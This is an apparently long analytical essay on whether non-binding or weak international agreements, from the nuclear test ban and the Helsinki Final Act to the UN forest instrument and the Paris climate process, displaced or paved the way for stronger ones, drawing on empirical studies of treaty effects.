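The 1996 treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. By September 2026 it had 179 parties, but nine of the 44 were not among them, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Its government blames the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

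The US Senate rejected the full test ban treaty in 1999. Senators disagreed about whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them and, as in 1963, about whether anyone could detect cheating.

Governments have nevertheless carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, compared with 1,446 between 1964 and 1996. Much of the decline came before the treaty, during the voluntary halts of the early 1990s. But France and China kept testing until 1996, the year they signed, which suggests that the treaty, or the prospect of it, influenced their decision to stop.

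That restraint has looked less secure since October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It wasn't clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, and some people thought he was referring to missiles. In February 2026, the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said the United States was ready to match the low-yield tests it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret, which both deny. In March, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), another official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions.

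The main American accusation concerns a small tremor that a station in Kazakhstan recorded on 22 June 2020. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Yeaw believes it was a Chinese test muffled by a large underground cavity. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that it can detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That threshold is a tenth of the five kilotons that the Geneva experts discussed in 1958, so detection has improved and the argument has moved to smaller explosions. The physicist Edward Teller warned about muffled tests that same year. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has now set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how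 to detect such tests.

### Whether a full ban was possible in 1963

How strongly the 33-year wait suggests that the partial ban hindered a full one depends on how likely a full ban was to begin with. Under the first section's assumptions, which include a 5 percent yearly chance of a strong agreement, if one arrives only in the 33rd year, the probability that the weak agreement hindered it is 76 percent. But if the original chance was only 1 percent a year, the same wait lowers that probability to 29 percent, because a long delay was likely anyway.

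Burr and Montford conclude that a full ban had become impossible by 1963 because the negotiators could not agree on how inspections would work. Kennedy was flexible about the number of inspections only if the two sides settled those arrangements, and Khrushchev disliked the idea of foreign inspectors. In numbers alone, the gap looks small in retrospect. Randall Forsberg, who later founded the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, learned that the talks had broken down over seven inspections against three and wondered why nobody had settled on five, according to a book published by Macmillan.

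Even if Khrushchev had accepted five inspections, the Senate would probably have been a second obstacle. The Joint Chiefs had made their support conditional on underground testing, which a full ban would have ended. A full ban would have failed if just 15 of the 80 senators who voted for the partial treaty had opposed it. It was therefore probably out of reach in 1963, and the partial treaty did not displace a full ban that governments were about to sign. It is harder to say whether the partial treaty made a full ban less likely over the following decade.

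A stronger partial agreement had been much closer in the spring of 1960. The negotiators had agreed to ban all but small underground tests and to suspend the small ones for a time. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension, which they might have done at a summit in Paris that May. But on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, which ended the chance of an agreement at the summit.

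## Human rights: declarations without enforcement

A government that breaks a test ban gives its rivals a reason to resume testing, but no government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, pointed out that human rights agreements involve little of this reciprocity, and that most governments regard how other countries treat their own people as peripheral to their interests. The early human rights texts were also either non-binding or unenforced, so if they changed what governments did, the most likely explanation is norm-building.

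### From the Universal Declaration to the covenants

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. Forty-eight countries voted for it and none against. The Soviet Union, five other communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission that drafted it, told the Assembly that the declaration was not a treaty and created no legal obligations.

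The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, was meant to be followed by a binding treaty. The UN General Assembly took 18 years to adopt one, as two covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. They took effect ten years later, in 1976, once enough countries had ratified them. Even then, a committee could do little more than examine governments' reports on their own conduct. It could hear individuals' complaints about civil and political rights only if their government had separately agreed to this, and it could not compel anyone to act on its findings.

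The Declaration probably didn't displace a stronger worldwide treaty. Neither superpower wanted outsiders to enforce human rights on its territory, and in 1953 the Eisenhower administration announced that the United States would not join the covenants.

Western European governments moved much faster. In 1950, they signed the European Convention on Human Rights, which they described in its preamble as "the first steps for the collective enforcement" of some of the rights in the Declaration. By 1959 they had a court. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later recommended a similar approach, starting with a few committed countries. The Declaration gave these governments a text to work from, but their recent experience of dictatorship and war better explains why they were willing to accept a court.

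### What the Soviet Union wanted at Helsinki

In August 1975, the leaders of 35 countries, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European country of any size except Albania, signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet government had wanted a European security conference since the 1950s, mainly so that the West would accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. It largely succeeded, because the signatories declared Europe's frontiers inviolable, although West Germany made sure that countries could still change them peacefully and by agreement.

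In return, western European governments insisted on a principle of respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. They also obtained promises to make it easier for divided families to reunite and for journalists to work abroad. None of this was legally binding. Soviet leaders expected to deflect criticism by citing another principle, that governments should not intervene in one another's internal affairs. But every government had promised to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full.

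Many people in the West thought the Soviet Union had gained recognition of its conquests in exchange for words. *The Wall Street Journal* urged President Ford not to attend. These critics might well have called the Final Act a shadow solution if Gardiner's term had existed.

### How citizens used the promises

In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence that the Soviet government was breaking its promises, and sent their reports to the other signatories. Activists formed similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. The US Congress set up its own commission to monitor compliance, and in 1978 American campaigners founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch.

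In 1976, Czechoslovakia put members of a rock band, the Plastic People of the Universe, on trial. About 240 people responded in January 1977 with Charter 77, a statement that asked the government to respect the rights it had already promised. They cited the Final Act but relied mainly on the two covenants, which Czechoslovakia had ratified a few months after Helsinki. Its ratification of the covenant on civil and political rights was the 35th, which brought that covenant into force. Charter 77 is therefore better evidence about binding promises that nobody enforces than about purely non-binding ones.

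The promises didn't protect the people who cited them. In 1978, a Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile. By September 1982, so many of the Moscow group were in prison or abroad that the three members still free disbanded it. Václav Havel, one of Charter 77's first spokesmen, spent almost four years in prison from 1979.

The signatories had also agreed to hold review meetings, which kept the subject open. In Belgrade in 1977 and 1978, the American delegate Arthur Goldberg raised the cases of individual prisoners, but Soviet delegates blocked any new commitment on rights. More Western governments joined in the criticism at Madrid between 1980 and 1983. At the Vienna meeting, which ended in January 1989, the signatories agreed that any of them could ask another about a particular case and expect a reply. The procedure had become stronger,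 but the Soviet government had also changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had been in power for nearly four years and wanted better relations with the West.

### Whether Helsinki helped end communist rule

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act contributed to the fall of communism in eastern Europe. According to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), he thinks that such commitments are mostly empty when governments make them, but that citizens can use them to bring about political change. In his account, communist governments signed because they wanted recognition and trade. Dissidents then used the text to organise and win allies abroad, and Western governments made better relations depend partly on human rights. When the crisis came in 1989, the opposition had leaders with a programme and a reputation,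 including Havel, who became president of Czechoslovakia that December.

Much of this chain is easy to document. The groups named themselves after Helsinki, sent their reports to the accord's signatories and used its language at home. It is harder to show that the groups brought down governments. Other historians emphasise the stagnation of the Soviet economy, the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, eastern Europe's debts to Western banks, nationalism, American military spending and, above all, Gorbachev's refusal to send troops. In Poland, the trade union Solidarity grew to around ten million members after strikes that began over meat prices and the dismissal of a shipyard worker.

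These explanations account better for the timing. Czechoslovakia had made the same promises when it imprisoned Havel in 1979 as when it gave way to him in 1989. Romania signed the Final Act but remained one of the harshest dictatorships in Europe until a violent uprising in December 1989. Communists soon lost their monopoly of power in Albania, which had refused to sign, and in Mongolia, which was not part of the conference, though both countries had their neighbours' example to follow. So the Final Act was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for the end of communist rule. It seems more likely to have influenced who led the opposition and how peacefully they took over.

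### Empty promises

Helsinki alone can't show how often such promises work. Researchers have tried to find out by statistically comparing countries that ratified human rights treaties with countries that did not.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) used data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had somewhat better records. But once she controlled for factors such as war and economic development, she found no treaty whose members reliably did better than expected, and several whose members seemed to do worse. Fully democratic countries were a partial exception. In an article for general readers, Hathaway added that countries in the 1987 Convention against Torture had, on average, almost the same torture practices as countries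 outside it.

Her explanation resembles the critics' case against weak agreements. Ratifying is easy for a government when hardly anyone checks what it does next, and it may relieve pressure for harder reforms. She did not claim to have proved this, since abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that do. She also thought that treaties might help in the long run by giving activists a public commitment to cite.

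Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 and scored each year's murders, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale. Allowing for a country's past record, wealth, trade, population and level of democracy, they found that countries tended to treat their citizens worse if they had ratified more of the six main human rights treaties. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its abuses became extreme in 1994 and 1995. The researchers could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop it, and the result lost statistical significance once they allowed for differences between individual years.

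Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called their theory "the paradox of empty promises" because it also has a hopeful side. Countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights records. In their main model, membership of about 230 more organisations offset the worse record associated with one more treaty, and the average country's citizens belonged to 495. They argued that treaties had made human rights a standard that campaigners could use against any government, even one that had ratified nothing. But governments that torture less may leave their citizens freer to join organisations, which could explain some of the correlation even after controlling for democracy.

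### Where treaties may help

Simmons thought this early research had framed the question badly. The number of treaties a country has ratified may mostly reflect how easy it finds ratification. The early studies also treated ratification as random and looked for the same effect in every country.

Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that a treaty can put a new issue before a legislature, give lawyers something to cite in court and encourage people to organise. People need both a motive and the means to campaign. Suppose the chance of a successful campaign is the product of the two, each measured from 0 to 1. People in a stable autocracy might have a motive of 0.9 but means of only 0.1, while people in a stable democracy might have a motive of 0.1 and means of 0.9. The chance is 9 percent in both. In a partly democratic country, with 0.5 for each, it is 25 percent.

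Her results broadly fit that pattern. *Treaties and Human Rights* (Chilton and Posner 2018) reports that she examined 13 agreements and associated seven with better practices, largely in countries that had been neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies since the war. Ratifying countries in this middle group tortured less. The women's rights treaty was associated with better access to education and work for women and girls in secular countries, and in countries where courts were independent enough to enforce the laws implementing it.

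Eric Neumayer's *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* (2005) also found that ratification was more likely to help in more democratic countries and where citizens took part in more international organisations. In very autocratic countries with a weak civil society, ratification had no effect or was associated with more abuse. The political scientist Emily Hencken Ritter disagrees. According to *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed* (2019), she argues in *Contentious Compliance* that treaties work best against the most repressive governments, partly because they change what people expect from their rulers.

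The Soviet dissidents don't fit Simmons's account easily. They lived in a stable autocracy and organised anyway, and the government crushed them as she would predict. But their reports had already reached people abroad whom the Soviet government couldn't arrest.

### How the measure changes the answer

Most of this research relies on yearly reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that the usual scores showed no improvement over 35 years because these monitors had changed how they find and interpret information.

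Suppose a government tortures 100 people a year and monitors discover 30 percent of the cases, so they report 30. Later, it tortures 60 people a year, but better-informed monitors discover 60 percent of the cases and report 36. Torture has fallen by 40 percent, but reported cases have risen by 20 percent. Because more countries have ratified treaties in later years, this error makes ratification look harmful. *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss, 2017) uses data that correct for the error and finds that countries that ratify treaties respect human rights more.

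Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had anticipated a related problem, that State Department reports might say more about torture after a country joined the torture convention. They checked a random sample of 15 countries and found no systematic increase. But they compared reports only within three years of ratification, while Fariss is concerned with a standard that has risen for every country over decades.

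Chilton and Posner then questioned the positive result. If a country's score rises by 0.1 points a year for 40 years, whatever it signs, and it ratifies a treaty halfway through, its average score will be 2 points higher after ratification than before. An analyst who ignores this trend will credit the treaty. In Fariss's corrected data, repression began to ease in the 1970s, before governments adopted the torture convention. When Chilton and Posner assigned ratifications to countries at random, they found effects as large as those of the real ratifications.

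They used deliberately simple models and did not test whether treaties work only in some kinds of country, so they did not refute Simmons. Their method also can't detect a benefit that reaches all countries at once. If the Universal Declaration made torture less acceptable everywhere, treaty members and non-members would have improved together. But Chilton and Posner think the improvement goes back centuries, in which case much of it has other causes.

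A later review of research on many kinds of treaty was no more encouraging. One of the researchers told Nautilus that human rights treaties had shown no significant effect in the intended direction. According to York University, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty in the review. That finding should be treated with some caution because 191 countries had joined the convention by 2001, leaving very few non-members for comparison.

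### Evidence from a lottery

The best recent evidence avoids the problem that governments choose what to sign. Since 2008, the UN Human Rights Council has reviewed every UN member state in turn, in an order it chose by lottery. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) uses this lottery to find out what a review changes. Each review includes a three-and-a-half-hour public session in which other governments question the country's delegates. In the first two rounds, a country received 150 recommendations on average.

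Schmidt found that a review makes governments more likely to grant amnesties to political opponents and to prosecute their own officials for past abuses. It makes them less likely to set up truth commissions, which might uncover further evidence against them. He found no change in overall respect for human rights. Surprisingly, the reforms were more common where courts placed fewer limits on the executive, perhaps because leaders there can act quickly when they want to look good.

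A released prisoner benefits whatever the government's motive. But the pattern suggests that governments choose measures that outsiders will notice and avoid those that would expose more of what they have done. Because every country is eventually reviewed, the lottery can show the effect of a review's timing but not the effect of having reviews at all.

### Promises to people who are not yet born

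Unenforced promises seem to have helped most where living people were suffering, knew their government was responsible, and could quote its promises against it, either safely at home or through allies abroad. These conditions partly held for fallout from nuclear tests until testing moved underground.

Future people meet none of the conditions. They can't organise, testify or go to court, so others have to act for them. Campaigners have often won rights for people other than themselves. For example, most British opponents of the slave trade had never been slaves. But they could draw on the testimony of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, while campaigners for people living in 2150 have only forecasts.

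Young people are the most obvious stand-ins for future generations. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, and the government tightened the law within months. Some of the complainants were young enough to expect to bear that burden themselves. The court held that people not yet born have no enforceable rights. It was also applying a binding constitution, whereas campaigners who have only a declaration have no binding law to rely on.

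Stand-ins who press only for their own interests will also achieve too little. In the earlier example of ten countries that emit the same pollutant, citizens who made their governments do everything that benefits the living would secure a cut of 10 percent, not the 50 percent that takes later generations into account. Norm-building by present victims can therefore help with the first part of such a problem without reducing the temptation to pass the rest on to later generations.

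In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations and agreed to review progress in the session that begins in 2028. Campaigners can quote it, as the Moscow group quoted the Final Act. But Orlov could name the prisoners whose treatment broke the promise, whereas a government accused of neglecting people in 2150 can reply that the forecasts are wrong or that later technology will solve the problem, and the people of 2150 can't contradict it.

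## Climate and forests after the 1992 Rio summit

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, more than thirty years before the 2024 declaration, governments signed a framework convention to protect the climate "for present and future generations". They also adopted a non-binding statement of principles on forests.

Comparing what followed the climate and forest texts is useful because much the same governments produced both in the same fortnight. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of signing a weaker text. Forests got the weaker one because more governments opposed a treaty, and that opposition would probably have held back later forest agreements whatever governments signed at Rio.

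### Why forests got only principles

In 1990, the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, called for a forest convention in time for the summit. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused. They pointed out that rich countries had cleared many of their own forests long ago, and suspected them of wanting a say over tropical forests without compensating developing countries for the income they would lose by conserving them.

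The forest text that all governments could accept has the words "non-legally binding" in its title. Governments affirmed their right to exploit their own resources, set no targets, created no new body, and promised only to keep the principles under review. The climate convention had no binding targets either, but it obliged its parties to report their emissions, meet every year, and examine at their first meeting whether rich countries' promises were adequate.

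### A forum without powers

Two temporary United Nations bodies discussed forests from 1995 to 2000 and produced about 270 proposals for action. Canada led the governments that still wanted a treaty, and the United States and Brazil were among those that didn't. In 2000, the two sides settled on the United Nations Forum on Forests, a permanent body open to every UN member, to promote good forest management and strengthen political commitment to it. The founding resolution also asked the Forum to consider, within five years, whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework.

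The Forum's 2005 session ended without agreement on what should come next. In 2007, governments adopted another non-binding text, now called the UN Forest Instrument. Its four objectives included reversing the loss of forest cover, and governments promised to make progress towards them by 2015. In 2017, they added a strategic plan with six goals and 26 targets for 2030. The first target is to increase the world's forest area by 3 percent, and each country decides what to contribute.

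Dimitrov, who coined the term *empty institution*, observed the forest negotiations and interviewed delegates. In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), he described how governments that could not agree on a treaty created a forum with no mandate to make policy, no money for poorer countries and no means of carrying out decisions. He argued that governments kept attending because they had come to accept that respectable states take part in environmental cooperation. In his 2020 article, he made the stronger claim that governments use such bodies as decoys to relieve pressure for real policy.

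Delegates had argued for years about whether to negotiate binding rules, so the Forum's lack of power was clearly deliberate. Opponents of a treaty wanted a powerless Forum, perhaps as a decoy, but supporters accepted it as a compromise in return for a promise to reconsider a legal framework, and they may well have seen it as a first step. The opponents got their way when the five years ran out.

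Defenders of the Forum can reply that obstructive states are to blame, because a forum can do only what its members allow. They have some support, since governments had refused a treaty in 1992, eight years before the Forum existed. The Forum probably didn't displace a treaty that was about to succeed. This reply is largely compatible with the view of Dimitrov, who also blames governments but argues that they can obstruct more easily when they have an institution to refer people to. To test that, we would need to know whether anyone stopped pressing for a treaty because of the Forum. Some campaigners, disappointed by Rio, had already stopped waiting for governments. In 1993 they joined with timber businesses to found the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests.

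### What happened to the forests

Deforestation has slowed since Rio. According to the *Global Forest Resources Assessment 2025*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it fell 38 percent, from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million a year between 2015 and 2025. New forest offset part of the clearance, so the net loss in the later period was about 4.1 million hectares a year. But new plantations do not replace everything that clearance destroys. Using satellite data, the World Resources Institute found that the tropics lost a record 6.7 million hectares of primary rainforest in 2024, almost half of it to fires.

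The Forum's first target, a 3 percent increase in forest area from 2015 to 2030, is far out of reach. The increase would be about 120 million hectares, but the world had lost about 41 million by 2025. To meet the target, forests would have to grow by a net 32 million hectares a year until 2030.

The slower clearance is also hard to attribute to the Forum. Brazil cut deforestation in its part of the Amazon from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, mainly by monitoring the forest by satellite, punishing illegal clearing and protecting more land. After a change of government weakened enforcement, clearance rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. It fell under the next government to about 5,800 in the year to July 2025. Brazil belonged to the Forum throughout, so membership does not readily explain why clearance rose and fell.

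Governments gave the climate a stronger text than they gave forests, yet yearly greenhouse gas emissions have risen by more than half since 1990. The two problems differ too much for us to judge the institutions by these outcomes alone, even though the outcomes favor the empty forest institution. A determined government can stop most illegal clearing within a few years, while ending the use of coal, oil and gas means replacing much of an economy's equipment. We learn more by checking what each climate agreement contributed to the next.

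### From Rio to Kyoto

The 1992 climate convention helped bring about the Kyoto Protocol. It required its parties to review whether their commitments were adequate, which they did at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. By then it was becoming clear that rich countries would not keep their voluntary promise to hold emissions in 2000 at the 1990 level. The parties concluded that the existing promises were inadequate and agreed to negotiate targets for rich countries, which they adopted in Kyoto two years later. Without the review clause, governments that wanted binding targets would still have had to persuade the others to discuss them. The forest principles contained no such clause.

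Governments signed the convention in 1992 as a starting point, but it also contributed to Kyoto's main weakness by narrowing what they could agree on in 1997. Under the convention, rich countries were to take the lead, so the negotiators in Berlin agreed that developing countries would get no new commitments. There was a good moral argument for this division, since rich countries had produced most of the past emissions. But in July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set targets for the United States and none for developing countries. President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve Kyoto, and his successor rejected it.

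Kyoto itself has a worse record as a step toward a stronger agreement. Gardiner quotes Yvo de Boer, then head of the UN climate secretariat, who said in 2008 that Kyoto had not worked if judged by emission reductions. The treaty set targets only for 2008 to 2012. Governments hoped to agree on a broader and deeper successor in Copenhagen in 2009, but instead produced a short text based on voluntary pledges, which had less legal force than Kyoto.

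Kyoto had a more durable result in Europe, where the European Union set up its carbon market in 2005 largely to help meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin, in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO₂ emissions despite low prices* (2020), estimated that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the total. That was almost half of the reduction European governments had promised under Kyoto. The market has outlasted the Kyoto targets, and the European Union has since tightened the market's emissions limits several times.

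### Copenhagen and the design of Paris

Dimitrov gives the Copenhagen Accord as one example of an empty institution, and it looked like one at the time. A small group of leaders drafted it in the last hours, and the full conference only "took note" of it. It stated a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and left space for countries to write in their own targets.

Gardiner recounts that the whole UN climate process seemed close to collapse, but that at Cancún in 2010 and Durban in 2011 the parties decided to develop the voluntary approach into an agreement on emissions after 2020. They completed this agreement, the Paris Agreement, in Paris in 2015. Its design is called *pledge and review* because each party sets its own target and the parties review the results together. They must submit new pledges every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last.

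Dimitrov could reply that people can find a use for an institution that its founders meant to be useless. That would protect his claim about the founders' intentions, but it would also make emptiness a poor predictor of what happens next. An observer in 2010 could have found every feature that Dimitrov says marks an empty institution and still been wrong about the future.

Copenhagen also influenced how strong Paris could be. Voluntary pledges had kept the United States, China and India in the process, while binding targets had driven the United States out and had never applied to China or India. After 2009, few governments seriously proposed returning to jointly negotiated targets. So the Accord probably made it more likely that governments would reach a universal agreement and that it would let each of them decide how much to do.

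### The pledges of 2025

The Paris design depends on successive rounds of pledges becoming stronger. Governments had to submit targets for 2035 by February 2025. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, reported for the climate news site Carbon Brief that about 95 percent of countries missed the deadline. By September 2025, 64 parties had submitted or announced new pledges. Only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1 percent of world emissions, had updated their 2030 targets, and no G20 member had strengthened its own.

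The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates each year the gap between the emissions that countries have pledged and the emissions that would meet the Paris goals. Tandon and Keating report that new pledges narrowed the 2035 gap to a 2°C path by 6 billion tonnes, while the 2030 gap did not change. About two thirds of all countries had submitted pledges by UNEP's next report, in October 2026. If these countries carry out all their pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 11 to 15 percent lower than in 2025, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of UNEP's summary. That reduction is roughly half the cut of about 24 percent needed to keep warming below 2°C.

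Some pledges also require nothing beyond what the country would have done anyway. UNEP expects Turkey and Russia to cut emissions faster than they have promised, much as Britain and Germany could meet their target for 2000 without a climate policy. It expects Britain and Canada to miss their current targets. Turkey and Russia would then have the better compliance record, even though Britain and Canada promised something harder.

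### How much warming UNEP expects

The table shows UNEP's projections of warming this century, in degrees Celsius above pre-industrial levels. UNEP's main estimates normally give the level that warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below.

| UNEP report | Current policies continue | Countries meet their pledges | They also meet net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 | 2.6–2.8 | 1.9 |
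| 2025 | 2.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2025, with a 90 percent chance | 3.3 | 2.8–2.9 | 2.3 |
| 2026 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

A 66 percent chance of staying below 2.8°C leaves a one in three chance of exceeding it. Gardiner welcomes UNEP's decision to add the 90 percent figures to its main graph in 2025, because they make the risk of extreme warming easier to see. On current policies there is a 10 percent chance of exceeding 3.3°C, and the uncertainty range around that estimate extends to 4.6°C. He thinks policies that carry this risk are likely to face criticism from most ethical perspectives.

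The projections can also change without any change in policy. The pledge-based estimate fell by 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of the drop to new methods and projected that the United States' departure from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C, leaving an improvement of about 0.1°C. A year later the estimate had risen again. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed the rise to the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

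The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would achieve seemed to narrow in 2026. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), this happened largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, which narrows the gap without any change in policy.

### UNEP's defence of Paris

In its 2025 report, UNEP argued that it was wrong to see the lack of climate action as a failure of the Paris Agreement. UNEP considered it "indisputable" that Paris had been a pivotal force behind climate ambition and action. According to Gardiner's summary, it gave four reasons: lower projected emissions, more net-zero pledges, better governance and accountability, and faster adoption of renewable energy.

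Gardiner disputes all four. He thinks the Paris process has itself obstructed better governance and taken up enormous amounts of time and effort. Renewable energy has grown quickly, but economic growth has outweighed its effect on emissions. Net-zero pledges are voluntary, and most fall due around the middle of the century, long after the politicians who make them have retired. He thinks this makes the pledges especially open to moral corruption.

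He focuses mostly on the lower projections, because politicians now cite them more than anything else. He complains, for example, that UNEP's graphs present current policies as the worst case, although governments can reverse those policies. This has happened in the United States, where policy reversals were the main reason UNEP raised its projection of the country's 2030 emissions by a billion tonnes in a single year.

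His argument that we should judge Paris by its own objective is less convincing as a reply to UNEP, which claimed only that the world would be on a worse course without the agreement. That could be true even though UNEP now agrees that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. He therefore needs his other argument, that UNEP has not shown that Paris caused the improvement.

### What caused the lower projections

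According to Tandon and Keating, UNEP's report estimates that the policies in place in 2015 would have led to warming of just below 4°C. In the report's summary, UNEP says that projections have fallen from 3–3.5°C since then. The higher figure is based on policies, and the lower range is presumably based on countries' pledges. Between 2015 and 2025, projected warming fell by a little over 1°C based on policies, and by 0.5–1.2°C based on pledges. Comparing 2015 policies with 2025 pledges gives a fall of about 1.6°C, but this sets what governments were doing then against what they say they will do now.

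Part of the fall in projected warming also comes from errors in earlier forecasts. Solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 predicted 3.9°C of warming because she expected solar power to stay expensive, and would have predicted 3.3°C had she known how cheap it would become. If the projection is now 2.8°C, her error accounts for 0.6°C of the fall. Paris could have caused at most the remaining 0.5°C, unless it also helped to make solar power cheap.

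Gardiner doesn't name the "other factors" that may have reduced the risk, but falling technology costs are the obvious candidate. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Costs had already dropped steeply before the Paris Agreement, helped by German subsidies that began in 2000 and by the expansion of Chinese factories.

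Climate policy helped make the technology cheaper, though. Manufacturers learned to make cheaper solar panels because governments had paid people to install expensive ones, partly out of concern about the climate. Hale described this kind of process, in which early action lowers the cost for those who follow. Governments that acted early, including those trying to meet Kyoto targets, therefore deserve some credit, but the 2015 Paris Agreement deserves less.

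The record of actual emissions is just as ambiguous. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If growth had continued at the earlier rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 8 percent higher, a difference of almost 5 billion tonnes. But the slowdown seems to have started before Paris. Growth was about 2.2 percent a year in the 2000s and less than 0.6 percent in the 2010s, according to UNEP's 2025 report, and half of the 2010s had passed before governments could act on the Paris agreement. China's economy was slowing in those years, and American power stations were switching from coal to gas.

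Gardiner also reports that in 2019 UNEP itself called the previous ten years a "lost decade", because emissions had roughly matched its 2009 forecast for a world with no new climate policies. This is strong evidence that the Copenhagen pledges achieved little. It is weaker evidence about the Paris Agreement, because governments adopted that agreement when the decade was more than half over and it concerned emissions after 2020.

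### Signs of an effect

Some changes can be traced to Paris. The conference invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, to report on warming of 1.5°C. In 2018, the panel concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to hold warming to that level. The following year, Britain's official advisers relied on that report when they recommended a net-zero target, which they said would fulfil the country's commitment under Paris. Parliament made the target law within two months. Britain already had a strict climate law and might have tightened it anyway, but many countries chose 2050 as their target date largely because of the report that the Paris conference had requested.

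Judges have also used the Paris Agreement. When a German court sent back the country's climate law in 2021, it measured the law against the Paris temperature limit, which the law itself had adopted as its aim. In 2025, the International Court of Justice said in an advisory opinion that 1.5°C remains the agreement's primary target. As with the Helsinki Final Act, people have used the text in ways its signatories could not fully control.

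It is much harder to say how far all this has reduced emissions. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Stechemesser and colleagues examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted since 1998 and found 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply afterwards. Most of the successes combined several measures, often including a tax or other price on carbon. This supports UNEP's view that climate policies have real effects, but it doesn't show which policies governments would not have adopted without Paris. Gardiner cites a 2025 study in which Jiang and colleagues do credit Paris with progress. They found that countries had reduced their carbon emissions per unit of economic output, but that economic growth had offset the benefit.

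The American case suggests that the Paris Agreement has limited influence over a government that rejects it. The United States joined, left, rejoined and left again as its presidents changed, and its climate policies changed too. Most other governments stayed in, but this is a modest success because they had not given up much by joining.

Paris probably lowered expected warming, mainly by giving supporters of climate policy in willing countries a common date and limit. The evidence isn't strong enough to make that contribution indisputable or to quantify it. It also doesn't show that Paris displaced something better. To show that, Gardiner would need to identify governments that would have done more without Paris, and there were few candidates after Copenhagen.

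### No deal at Antalya

The parties next had a chance to go further at their annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It ended on 22 November without the political statement that usually sums up the meeting. The last conference to end without one was in Copenhagen in 2009, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*.

The dispute was mainly about fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023, governments had agreed for the first time to move away from them. More than 130 countries wanted to repeat that commitment, but Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted. The final draft, called the Antalya Pact, acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C and set a goal of supplying 35 percent of the world's final energy as electricity by 2035. It promoted carbon capture but did not mention coal, oil or gas.

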